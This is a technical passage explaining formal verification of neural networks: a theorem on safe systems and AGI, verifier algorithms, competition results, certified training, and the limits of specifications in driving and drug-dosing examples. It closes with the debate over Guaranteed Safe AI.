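- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that no system can be all three. One of the tasks is to decide whether a computer program always stops. In the simplest case, the system A always gives the same response to the same question and never runs forever. We can then write a program G that runs A on the question "Does G always stop?" G runs forever if A's response is "yes" and stops immediately otherwise.

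1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. Since A is safe, it never gives this answer.
2. G therefore stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these two steps and prove that G stops, but A can never say so.

Training a new system to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G that queries the new system about G itself. The result also doesn't depend on programs that might run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version about finding a route through a finite network of T points. For some networks, the system must run for almost T steps or answer "don't know", even though a short proof shows that no route exists.

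The proof is correct, but the definitions make the conclusion sound broader than it is. A single unsolved problem disqualifies a system as an AGI, even if the system could solve every problem in science except certain questions about its own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of useful problems.

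People have the same limitation. Suppose G sends its question to a careful mathematician, Alice, and runs forever if she answers "yes". Alice can follow the proof as well as anyone, but answering "yes" would make her wrong. A colleague who trusts her can safely answer "yes" because G doesn't query the colleague, and another AI system could do so for the same reason. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

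The human's proof also makes the strong assumption that A is safe, which nobody has proved. If A is not safe, it might answer "yes" and G might run forever. The human's solution is therefore "provably correct" only if we take A's safety as an established fact.

Panigrahy and Sharan offer a second version for systems that may sometimes be wrong, but it defines safety oddly. If a system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. Suppose a program always halts, and a system outputs "halts" half the time and "don't know" the other half. The system never makes a false claim, yet it violates this definition because 0.5 is more than 0.25 away from 1. The second version is therefore not simply a relaxation of the first.

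The theorem is no obstacle for a road-sign classifier, because the label it gives a sign doesn't change the sign, so the classifier can't make its own answer false. The theorem matters for systems that may have to answer questions about themselves, such as an AI model that checks programs, some of which call the same model.

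## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim about every input in a region. It can cover all 10^71,820 one-step variants of a photograph without listing them because a trained network is a formula, and the verifier has access to every number in it. We can show that x² + 1 is positive for every x without trying each value, and a verifier works on a much longer formula in a similar way.

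### What the verifier has to prove

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The most common one for image classifiers is local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every input within the perturbation radius of a given input. Suppose a road-sign network gives each of the 43 labels a score and returns the label with the highest score. If x₀ is a photograph that it labels "stop", the network is locally robust around x₀ at radius ε when

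score of "stop" on x > score of k on x

for every other label k, and for every image x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, calls this property local prediction stability.

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so certified accuracy counts a proof of robustness only if the network also labels the image correctly.

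Specifications can also cover properties unrelated to small changes in a photograph. Ladner and colleagues describe one for a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last. It requires the estimate to stay in a certain range whenever the sensor readings are in certain ranges. Another specification, for networks that help run databases, requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Many requirements are much harder to write down, such as "recognise every stop sign that a driver would recognise".

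A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that never proves anything is sound and one that calls every property proved is complete. A useful verifier has to be sound, but it can be incomplete if it proves enough. Some verifiers promise both. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of a verifier called PyRAT say that its bounds always contain every real output, and that for ReLU networks it always reaches a true-or-false answer given enough time. (These are claims about the method, and a program that implements a sound method can still return wrong verdicts.)

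### A proof by hand

Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and returns zero otherwise. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. Take a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

The specification is that f(x) is positive for every x from −1 to 1.

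The simplest method is to follow the range of possible values through the network:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8, so ReLU(x − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.8.
3. The lowest possible total is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the highest is 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5.

These interval bounds are sound, because f(x) always stays between −0.3 and 1.5. But they don't settle whether f(x) can be negative, because the range can include values the network never produces. Here, the network never produces the negative ones. An output of −0.3, for example, would require x to be at most 0, so that the first ReLU returns 0, and also to be 1, so that the second returns 0.8. The range includes −0.3 because the interval method bounds each ReLU separately, without using the fact that both receive the same x.

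To get an exact answer, we can split the problem by the sign of each ReLU's input. Within each case, every ReLU either copies its input or returns zero, so f is a straight line:

| x | x − 0.2 | Inputs in this case | f(x) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | −1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 + x | 0.5 |
| positive | positive | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 + x − (x − 0.2) = 0.7 | 0.7 |
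| negative | positive | none | | |

The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds.

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and each further ReLU can double the number if it is undecided, meaning its input can be positive or negative within the region. If x ran only from 0.3 to 1, both ReLUs would always be active and there would be only one case to check. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2^n cases, about a million for 20 and 2 × 10^90 for 300. Some combinations may be impossible, like the last row of the table, but the verifier still has to rule them out. A smaller region usually leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, which is one reason verifiers handle small perturbation radii more easily.

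### Constraint solving

Some verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the specification. If a verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. For the tiny network, a counterexample would be an x between −1 and 1 for which f(x) is zero or less.

All of these conditions except the ReLUs are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves systems of linear conditions efficiently. A solver could treat each ReLU as either active or inactive and run simplex on every combination. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this approach doesn't scale to large networks, because the number of simplex runs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

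Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended simplex to handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the two to disagree. It then works roughly as follows:

1. Find values that satisfy the linear conditions.
2. Look for a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and change one of the two to repair it.
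3. If the repair breaks another condition, repair that one in turn.
4. If repairs to one ReLU keep failing, split on it by assuming that it is active, and later that it is inactive.

On the tiny network, the solver might start with x = 0 and set the second ReLU's output to 0.5, which brings the total down to zero. But that ReLU's input is −0.2, so its output should be 0. Raising the input to 0.5 would make x equal to 0.7, so the first ReLU would have to return 0.7, and the total would also be 0.7. No repair works, and after splitting, the solver finds a contradiction in every case, which proves the property.

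Delaying the splits makes the method practical. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which reduced the number of possibilities by at least a factor of ten. *DeepSafe* (2017) uses Reluplex to check robustness and describes it as sound and complete. In the worst case, Reluplex still has to go through exponentially many combinations.

Another exact method gives each ReLU a switch variable that must be 0 or 1, then uses a general-purpose solver for the resulting mixed-integer program. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that this encoding needs a known limit on the size of each ReLU's input. Such limits always exist if the specification bounds every input to the network, as local robustness does.

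### Linear bounds

Interval bounds are fast to compute but don't capture how neurons depend on each other. Linear bound propagation captures some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs instead of two fixed numbers.

Urban works through a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, that produces two scores. Interval bounds put the first score between 0 and 10 and the second between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which score is higher. But if we write each neuron as a linear expression, the scores are 3s + 2 and s − 1, where s is the sum of the inputs. The first is always at least 2 and the second at most 1, so the label never changes.

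That calculation is exact because none of the ReLUs feeding the scores is undecided. An undecided ReLU has a bend, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

where the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the tiny network, x − 0.2 lies between −1.2 and 0.8, so the second ReLU is at most 0.4x + 0.4. The first is at least αx. Together these give

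f(x) ≥ 0.5 + αx − (0.4x + 0.4) = 0.1 + (α − 0.4)x

DeepPoly, one of the methods in Urban's lecture, picks a slope α of 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. Here the rule gives α = 0, and the bound's lowest value is −0.3, no better than with intervals. But with α = 0.4, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1 everywhere, which proves without splitting that f is positive.

In a real network, the verifier must choose a slope for every undecided ReLU. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Bad slopes can make the bound too loose to be useful, but it remains sound because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line.

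### Branch-and-bound

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) is at least 0.4. This is true, but the best linear bound is only 0.1. Splitting both ReLUs would settle the question, but one split is enough if we compute new linear bounds afterwards:

- If x is negative, x − 0.2 is negative too. Both ReLUs return zero and f(x) = 0.5.
- If x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns x. The input of the second now lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so its upper line becomes 0.8x. Therefore f(x) ≥ 0.5 + x − 0.8x = 0.5 + 0.2x, which is at least 0.5.

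In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region, bounds each part, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose. One split can decide many other ReLUs, as it did for negative x, so the verifier may settle a problem with 2^n possible cases after checking a small fraction of them. The size of that fraction depends heavily on which ReLUs it splits.

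A verifier can also split the range of an input, as PyRAT does on smaller problems. Splitting works well with five inputs but is infeasible for a photograph, because halving the range of each of its 150,528 values would produce 2^150,528 parts.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026, as in 2025, ran linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, which can bound many subproblems at once. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from contradictions found during the search. Several tools also attack the network first to look for a counterexample, since finding one proves the property false.

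### Decidable but hard

A problem is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer. For ReLU networks, a program can do this by checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For each combination, the network is linear, and so are the conditions under which that combination occurs. Checking whether a counterexample exists is then a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A network with n ReLUs needs at most 2^n of these checks, so the program always finishes with the right answer.

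Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding properties of ReLU networks, which are a restricted class of programs that perform a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs and then stop. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. These arbitrary programs can loop forever or run other programs, including the one that is checking them, and the proof by Panigrahy and Sharan relied on such a program. The theorem could apply again to a system that runs a network in an endless loop with unlimited memory.

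In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for classifiers of any design, including random forests. They treat a classifier as a continuous function that may give no answer for some inputs, such as those exactly on a boundary between two labels. They prove that a program can determine whether a classifier gives the same label to every point within distance ε of an input, though it may run forever in borderline cases, such as when another label appears at a distance of exactly ε but no closer. They don't intend their procedures for practical use and make no claim about running time.

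The main difficulty is the time verification can take. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a counterexample can be checked quickly once found, but a method that was fast on every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, asks whether we can make a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" all true at once. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

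1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Each clause gets one such expression, with 1 − x in place of x for a "not", and the network adds up the results. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Any verifier that could always quickly decide whether the network reaches this total could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

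The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, and Sälzer and Lange found that the original proof by Katz and colleagues didn't ensure this, since an input of 0.5 would also pass its check. They replaced the check with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which had assumed without argument that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. In their version, someone who wants to show that a counterexample exists only has to list which ReLUs are active, and a linear program finds the rest. There is no equally short way, as far as anyone knows, to show that a counterexample does not exist, so proving a true property can take much longer than confirming that a property is false.

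Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also hard if all the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. Limiting the number of ReLUs to a fixed maximum makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but for networks of the sizes people use, the number of cases would still be enormous.

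NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. One group of tasks in VNN-COMP 2026 consisted of 100 random 3SAT puzzles turned into networks in much this way, with up to 100 variables each. Trying every assignment for 100 variables would take about 10^30 attempts, yet four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles.

### Proving properties of an aircraft system

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype made up of 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, such as turning or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course.

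Engineers can specify what an aircraft collision-avoidance system should do more easily than they can specify what a stop sign looks like. For example, the network must always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruding aircraft is far enough away, and must never do so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Each property covers every encounter of the kind it describes, not just small variations on one recorded encounter. Reluplex proved several such properties when earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

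The standard set has ten properties. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, which makes 186 tasks. In 2017 the tasks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per task. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

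The property holds in 139 tasks. In the other 47, the verifiers found a counterexample, so the prototype networks violate some of the requirements. SobolBox, a tool that only runs the network on well-chosen inputs, found counterexamples in 42 of those 47 tasks. Such a search is very effective when a network has only five input variables, but it can't prove that a property holds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved the property in only 54 of the 139 tasks where it holds.

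### Randomized smoothing

Exact verification becomes very slow for large networks with many undecided ReLUs. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's majority vote on many noisy copies of an image, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's internals. This vote acts as a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose the noise in each value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier labels a noisy copy of a photograph "stop" with probability p, which is above one half. An attacker now moves the photograph by a distance r, measured in a straight line. The worst case is again a flat boundary, which here lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the photograph, with Φ the normal distribution function as before. The attacker gains most by moving straight towards it. As long as the photograph stays on its own side of the boundary, more than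 half of the noisy copies still get the label "stop". The smoothed classifier's label therefore can't change within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If we also know that no other label has a probability above q, the radius can be larger:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the first formula gives a radius of 0.32 for p = 90% and 0.58 for p = 99%.

The formula is exact, but the method can only estimate p by sampling, so each certificate is a statistical claim of the same kind as the rule of three. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "stop", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993. This gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 in the example. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 5 × 10^14 copies. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

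A radius of 0.95 covers a change of about four steps out of 255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing every value by one step gives a distance of 1.52, which is outside the radius. The radius does cover larger changes to a few values.

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size, but its guarantees are not certain. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each image, so it would not protect a car that used the original network alone. Some competition tools make a similar trade-off. For example, NNV has an additional mode based on conformal prediction, which can handle larger networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

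### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 gave 13 verifiers up to 3,373 tasks in its main track, and α,β-CROWN settled the most, 3,164. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The tasks vary enormously, as these examples show:

| Task group | Network parameters | Inputs covered by one task | Most tasks settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
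| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | wide ranges of five values | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | a box around rewordings of one sentence, in 30 values | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | small changes to every value | 178 of 200 |
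| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 per value | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The largest network here has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, which makes it as large as many networks in practical use, but the image tasks cover only small regions around individual photographs. The problems with wide input regions all have few inputs. In the sentence filters, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that then processes them.

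The shares in the last column aren't general success rates either. The organisers of the TinyImageNet group, for example, removed images that a simple method could verify, to make the tasks harder.

The road-sign networks were binarized, meaning that most of their weights can only be +1 or −1. The two better ones labelled 96.5% and 95.3% of German test images correctly. Each of the 45 tasks was to determine whether the label stays the same within a given radius of a photograph, with nine photographs and five radii. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 tasks, and no tool proved local robustness in any. Binarized networks are unusual and their abrupt steps are awkward for verifiers, so other road-sign networks might not do as badly.

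The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write the code. It combines most of the techniques described above, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound. It settled 3,108 tasks and scored 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN and 1,813.6 for PyRAT in third place. Research groups had spent years developing several of the tools it beat. Most of the methods were already public, so Vibecheck is better evidence that AI agents can implement and combine verification methods than that they can invent new ones.

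### What certified training costs

Ordinary networks are hard to verify and usually have adversarial examples, so the best certified results come from networks trained to be verified. In certified training, developers compute bounds on the network's scores for all inputs within the perturbation radius and adjust the network until the bounds guarantee that the correct label scores highest. They usually use interval bounds because these are fast enough to compute at every training step.

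Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with a method called MTL-IBP, which combines a penalty based on interval bounds with one based on attacked images. α,β-CROWN then tried to verify 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
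| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Good ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, a change that people can't see, the CNN-7 loses more than 11 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, it mislabels 43% of them. For most uses, this loss far outweighs the protection against attacks, because unaltered photographs are far more common than attacked ones.

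Some of the accuracy lost in certified training may be due to robustness itself, since a network can't be both correct and robust on images close to another class. But certified training also penalises networks that are already robust if their bounds are loose. The output of the tiny network f never falls below 0.5, but its interval lower bound is −0.3 because interval bounds don't account for two large terms cancelling out. Training on these bounds would push the network away from such cancellations even though they are harmless, which rules out many accurate networks along with the fragile ones.

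Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is, because a timeout counts as a failure. At 2/255, the narrower CNN-7 is robust on at least 66.04% of the images, and the true figure would be 72.62% if it were robust on every image that timed out. For the wide version the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it could be more robust than the narrower one despite its lower certified accuracy. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, and those attempts took about five weeks of computing.

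## The gap between a specification and correct behaviour

A verifier proves that a network meets a specification, so a proof is only as useful as the specification. For example, a network can be locally robust around every test photograph and still misread a road sign that is not in the test set.

### What a local robustness proof leaves out

The narrower CIFAR-10 network from the certified training results has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. Each of the 6,604 proofs behind that figure covers only images whose pixel values are all within two steps of those in one photograph. A new photograph of the same object will almost never be that close. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel is enough to exceed that limit, because a value on the edge between a white ship and dark water can change by 100 steps or more.

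We can still use the 66.04% to predict that the network will label about 66% of new images from the same distribution correctly and robustly, give or take a percentage point. But this is an estimate from a sample, like any test accuracy, and the proofs don't identify which new images belong to the 66%. A car with enough computing power could run the verifier on every photograph as it arrives. A successful proof would show that the label is stable, but not that it is right, because the car has no independent record of which sign is in front of it.

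Even for the test images, the proof relies on human labels to define the correct answer. If someone has labelled a photograph of a 60 sign as a 50, and the network answers "50" throughout the region, the result counts towards certified accuracy, although the verifier has proved that the network is wrong on every image there. The specification also assumes that no change within the radius alters the right answer. This is safe for a clear photograph and a radius of two steps, but less safe for a distant sign a few pixels wide.

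### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

What we would like to prove about a car is closer to "the network detects the pedestrian in every image that shows one". A short argument explains why nobody can do this yet:

1. A proof needs a formal property. For a network that reads camera images, this means a condition on pixel values.
2. Nobody knows a formal condition that holds for exactly those images that show a pedestrian.
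3. A definition learned from examples is itself a classifier, with an error set of its own.
4. So any proof about pedestrians is, for now, a proof about a definition that is sometimes wrong.

No formal condition is currently known, though no one has proved that finding one is impossible. However, if someone found one that a computer could check quickly, engineers could use it as the classifier and wouldn't need the network.

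One way around the problem is to define scenes instead of images. A programmer can state exactly where a three-dimensional pedestrian stands, how tall the pedestrian is and how the light falls, then compute the image a camera would take. The specification becomes "detect the pedestrian in every image that this program can produce from these scenes". The indoor-object tasks in VNN-COMP, which use tiny camera movements, are a modest example. However, the specification covers only the pedestrians that the program can draw. It may leave out someone carrying a mattress, and no proof about the program's images would reveal the omission.

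### A learned definition of a right-hand bend

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried the learned definition on a real driving network. Audi had developed the network as a standby system that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. The team wanted to prove that if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left. The second half is easy to formalise, because steering is a number. The first half is a property of an image, so they proceeded as follows:

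1. People label images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. A small extra network, the characterizer, learns to reproduce these labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons in one of the driving network's last layers.
3. The team records the range of values that these neurons take on the training images, and sometimes also the range of the differences between neighbouring neurons.
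4. A solver looks for neuron values within those ranges that make the characterizer answer "bends right" while the driving network steers far left. If there are none, the property holds within those ranges.
5. On the road, a monitor raises a warning whenever the neuron values leave the recorded ranges, since the proof no longer applies.

The recorded ranges are necessary because a proof over every possible image fails. The solver always finds a counterexample, such as an image without any texture, but experts reject it because no camera on a road would take it. Working only with the last layers also keeps the problem small enough for exact methods.

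Using training images from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, Cheng and colleagues proved that a neural network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight in such a bend, which seems a more likely mistake. They suspected that the proof failed because of the network itself.

The proof applies to images that the characterizer recognises as strong right-hand bends. Let γ be the probability that an image shows such a bend and the characterizer misses it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network steers safely on any training images that the characterizer got wrong. Suppose 5% of images show such a bend and the characterizer misses 1% of those. Then γ is 1 in 2,000, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces an image that the proof doesn't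 cover about once a minute.

The only way to measure γ is to test the characterizer on labelled images, so the rule of three applies again. Showing that γ is below one in a billion takes three billion independent images without a miss. When a formal proof depends on a learned definition, its claim about the road can therefore be no stronger than what testing can show about that definition.

Cheng and colleagues don't discuss a further reason for doubt, which is that the characterizer reads neurons inside the driving network and so depends on the same earlier layers. If fog prevents those layers from detecting a bend, the driving network may steer wrongly and the characterizer may miss the bend on the same image. The proof would then leave out the images most likely to cause steering errors. A separate characterizer with its own camera input would avoid some of this, but the solver would then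 have to analyse both networks from the pixels up.

Some definitions could not be learned. A characterizer the team trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. According to the team, a network that outputs only a path discards whatever it doesn't need for the path, so the information about those vehicles was gone by the last layers.

### An exact specification for drug doses

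The problem largely disappears when a network's inputs are a few measured quantities. In the aircraft system ACAS Xu, "the intruder is far away" is a condition on one of five input numbers. Drug dosing is similar, and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a property in that setting that holds for an unlimited time.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The specification requires that the concentration never exceed a safe limit, C_safe.

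The proof relies on a standard model that treats the body as a single container. After a dose D by mouth, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D × k_a / (V (k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

where k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k_e the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak after ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) hours, then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as K × D, with K a constant for each patient. The effects of several doses add up.

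Sirman and colleagues reduce the claim about all future times to a claim about one decision. If the current concentration is c, the network must choose a dose such that

c + K × dose ≤ C_safe

Suppose the limit is 40 units and the concentration is 25. The dose may then add at most 15 at its peak. If the interval between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak, the earlier doses are past their peaks by the time of the next one. Their combined concentration can then only fall, and the new dose adds no more than the remaining margin. By induction, the limit holds after any number of doses.

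Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, confirmed that the condition on one dose implies safety at all times. Marabou, a solver that builds on Reluplex, checked the condition on the network, which is possible because K is fixed and the condition is therefore linear in the dose. The check covers all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count in a set range.

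The result depends on several assumptions:

- The body behaves like one container. Sirman and colleagues note that more accurate models of vancomycin use several.
- Patients swallow the drug. Doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- The constants for each patient are right. If V is really 20% smaller than assumed, each dose raises the concentration by 25% more. In the example, a dose that should add 15 units adds 18.75, and the concentration passes the limit.
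- The blood measurement before each dose is exact.
- Marabou's answer is right. Rocq accepts it as an axiom because the software that connects the two doesn't yet produce a certificate that Rocq could check.
- Very small doses count as zero. The network always gives a slightly positive dose, even when the concentration is already at the limit.

The theorem also has a gap. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the network has given. Any drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose but is then left out of the sum, so a patient who starts at 30 units could later be above the limit while the formula's total stays below it. The omission is probably harmless in practice, because a real blood test measures all of the drug, and the theorem would be easy to extend. But Rocq couldn't have caught it, because Rocq checks whether a proof establishes the statement,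 not whether the statement is the one a doctor would want.

The specification also leaves out whether the patient recovers. A network that never gives any vancomycin would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since their aim was to show that the method works.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of advanced AI should aim for proofs of a similar form. Their approach has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks the outputs against both. Outputs take effect only after they pass this check. In the dosing study, the model of the body serves as the world model and the limit on concentration as the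 safety specification.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, criticised this plan in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Andrew Dickson argued against it at greater length in an essay. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the approach, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* in reply to both.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a large AI model has far too many parameters to reason about formally, and Ammann largely accepts this. The guarantees in Guaranteed Safe AI are about what happens in the world model when an output takes effect, so nobody has to prove anything about how the AI system produced that output. Steve Omohundro, another supporter, describes the verifier as a gatekeeper. The AI system can compute a solution by any method, but it must supply a proof with each one, and checking a proof takes little computation.

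The main disagreement is about the world model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander. Its engineers formally verified that its onboard software matched its design, but they had no proof that the landing on Mars would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying particular threats directly.

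Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. The dosing study could likewise replace its single value of V with a range. If V might be up to 20% smaller than the best estimate, the network's largest allowed doses would have to be a fifth lower, and the proof would then hold for every value in the range.

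This is a good answer where scientists know the range, but we must still establish that the real value lies inside it. Ammann's own example shows the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot was good enough to beat most people. Ammann concedes that the error from this simplification has no certified limit, and suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller when real data depart from the simulation. Hatfield-Dodds answered that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee.

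Dickson also objects that supporters promise a failure rate of zero, although engineers of physical systems can only estimate failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper bound on a probability. For example, it could show that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C while it operates. Such a bound is enough for most purposes, since nobody demands zero risk from an aircraft.

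A proof can put an upper bound on the chance of harm, but the bound holds only inside the model the proof uses. Suppose the proved bound is 1%, and we think there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. In the worst case, such an omission makes harm certain, so the overall bound is about 6%. If the proved bound is one in a billion and the chance of a serious omission is one in a thousand, the overall bound is about one in a thousand, and improving the proof further would make no practical difference. We would need more confidence in the model, which has to come from experiments and experience.

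People disagree just as much about whether anyone can write the safety specification. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that machines which synthesise DNA should carry a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said it would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For viruses, Ammann proposes a cautious substitute test of whether any protein the sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, just as a filter with a low threshold blocks some harmless cases. It needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it wouldn't cover a sequence that is harmful for another reason, such as a gene for a toxin.

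Omohundro says the proposal was more modest. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. This specification is easy to write because comparing a sequence with a list is an exact task. But the board must judge which sequences are harmless, and the proof would be just as valid if the board made a mistake.

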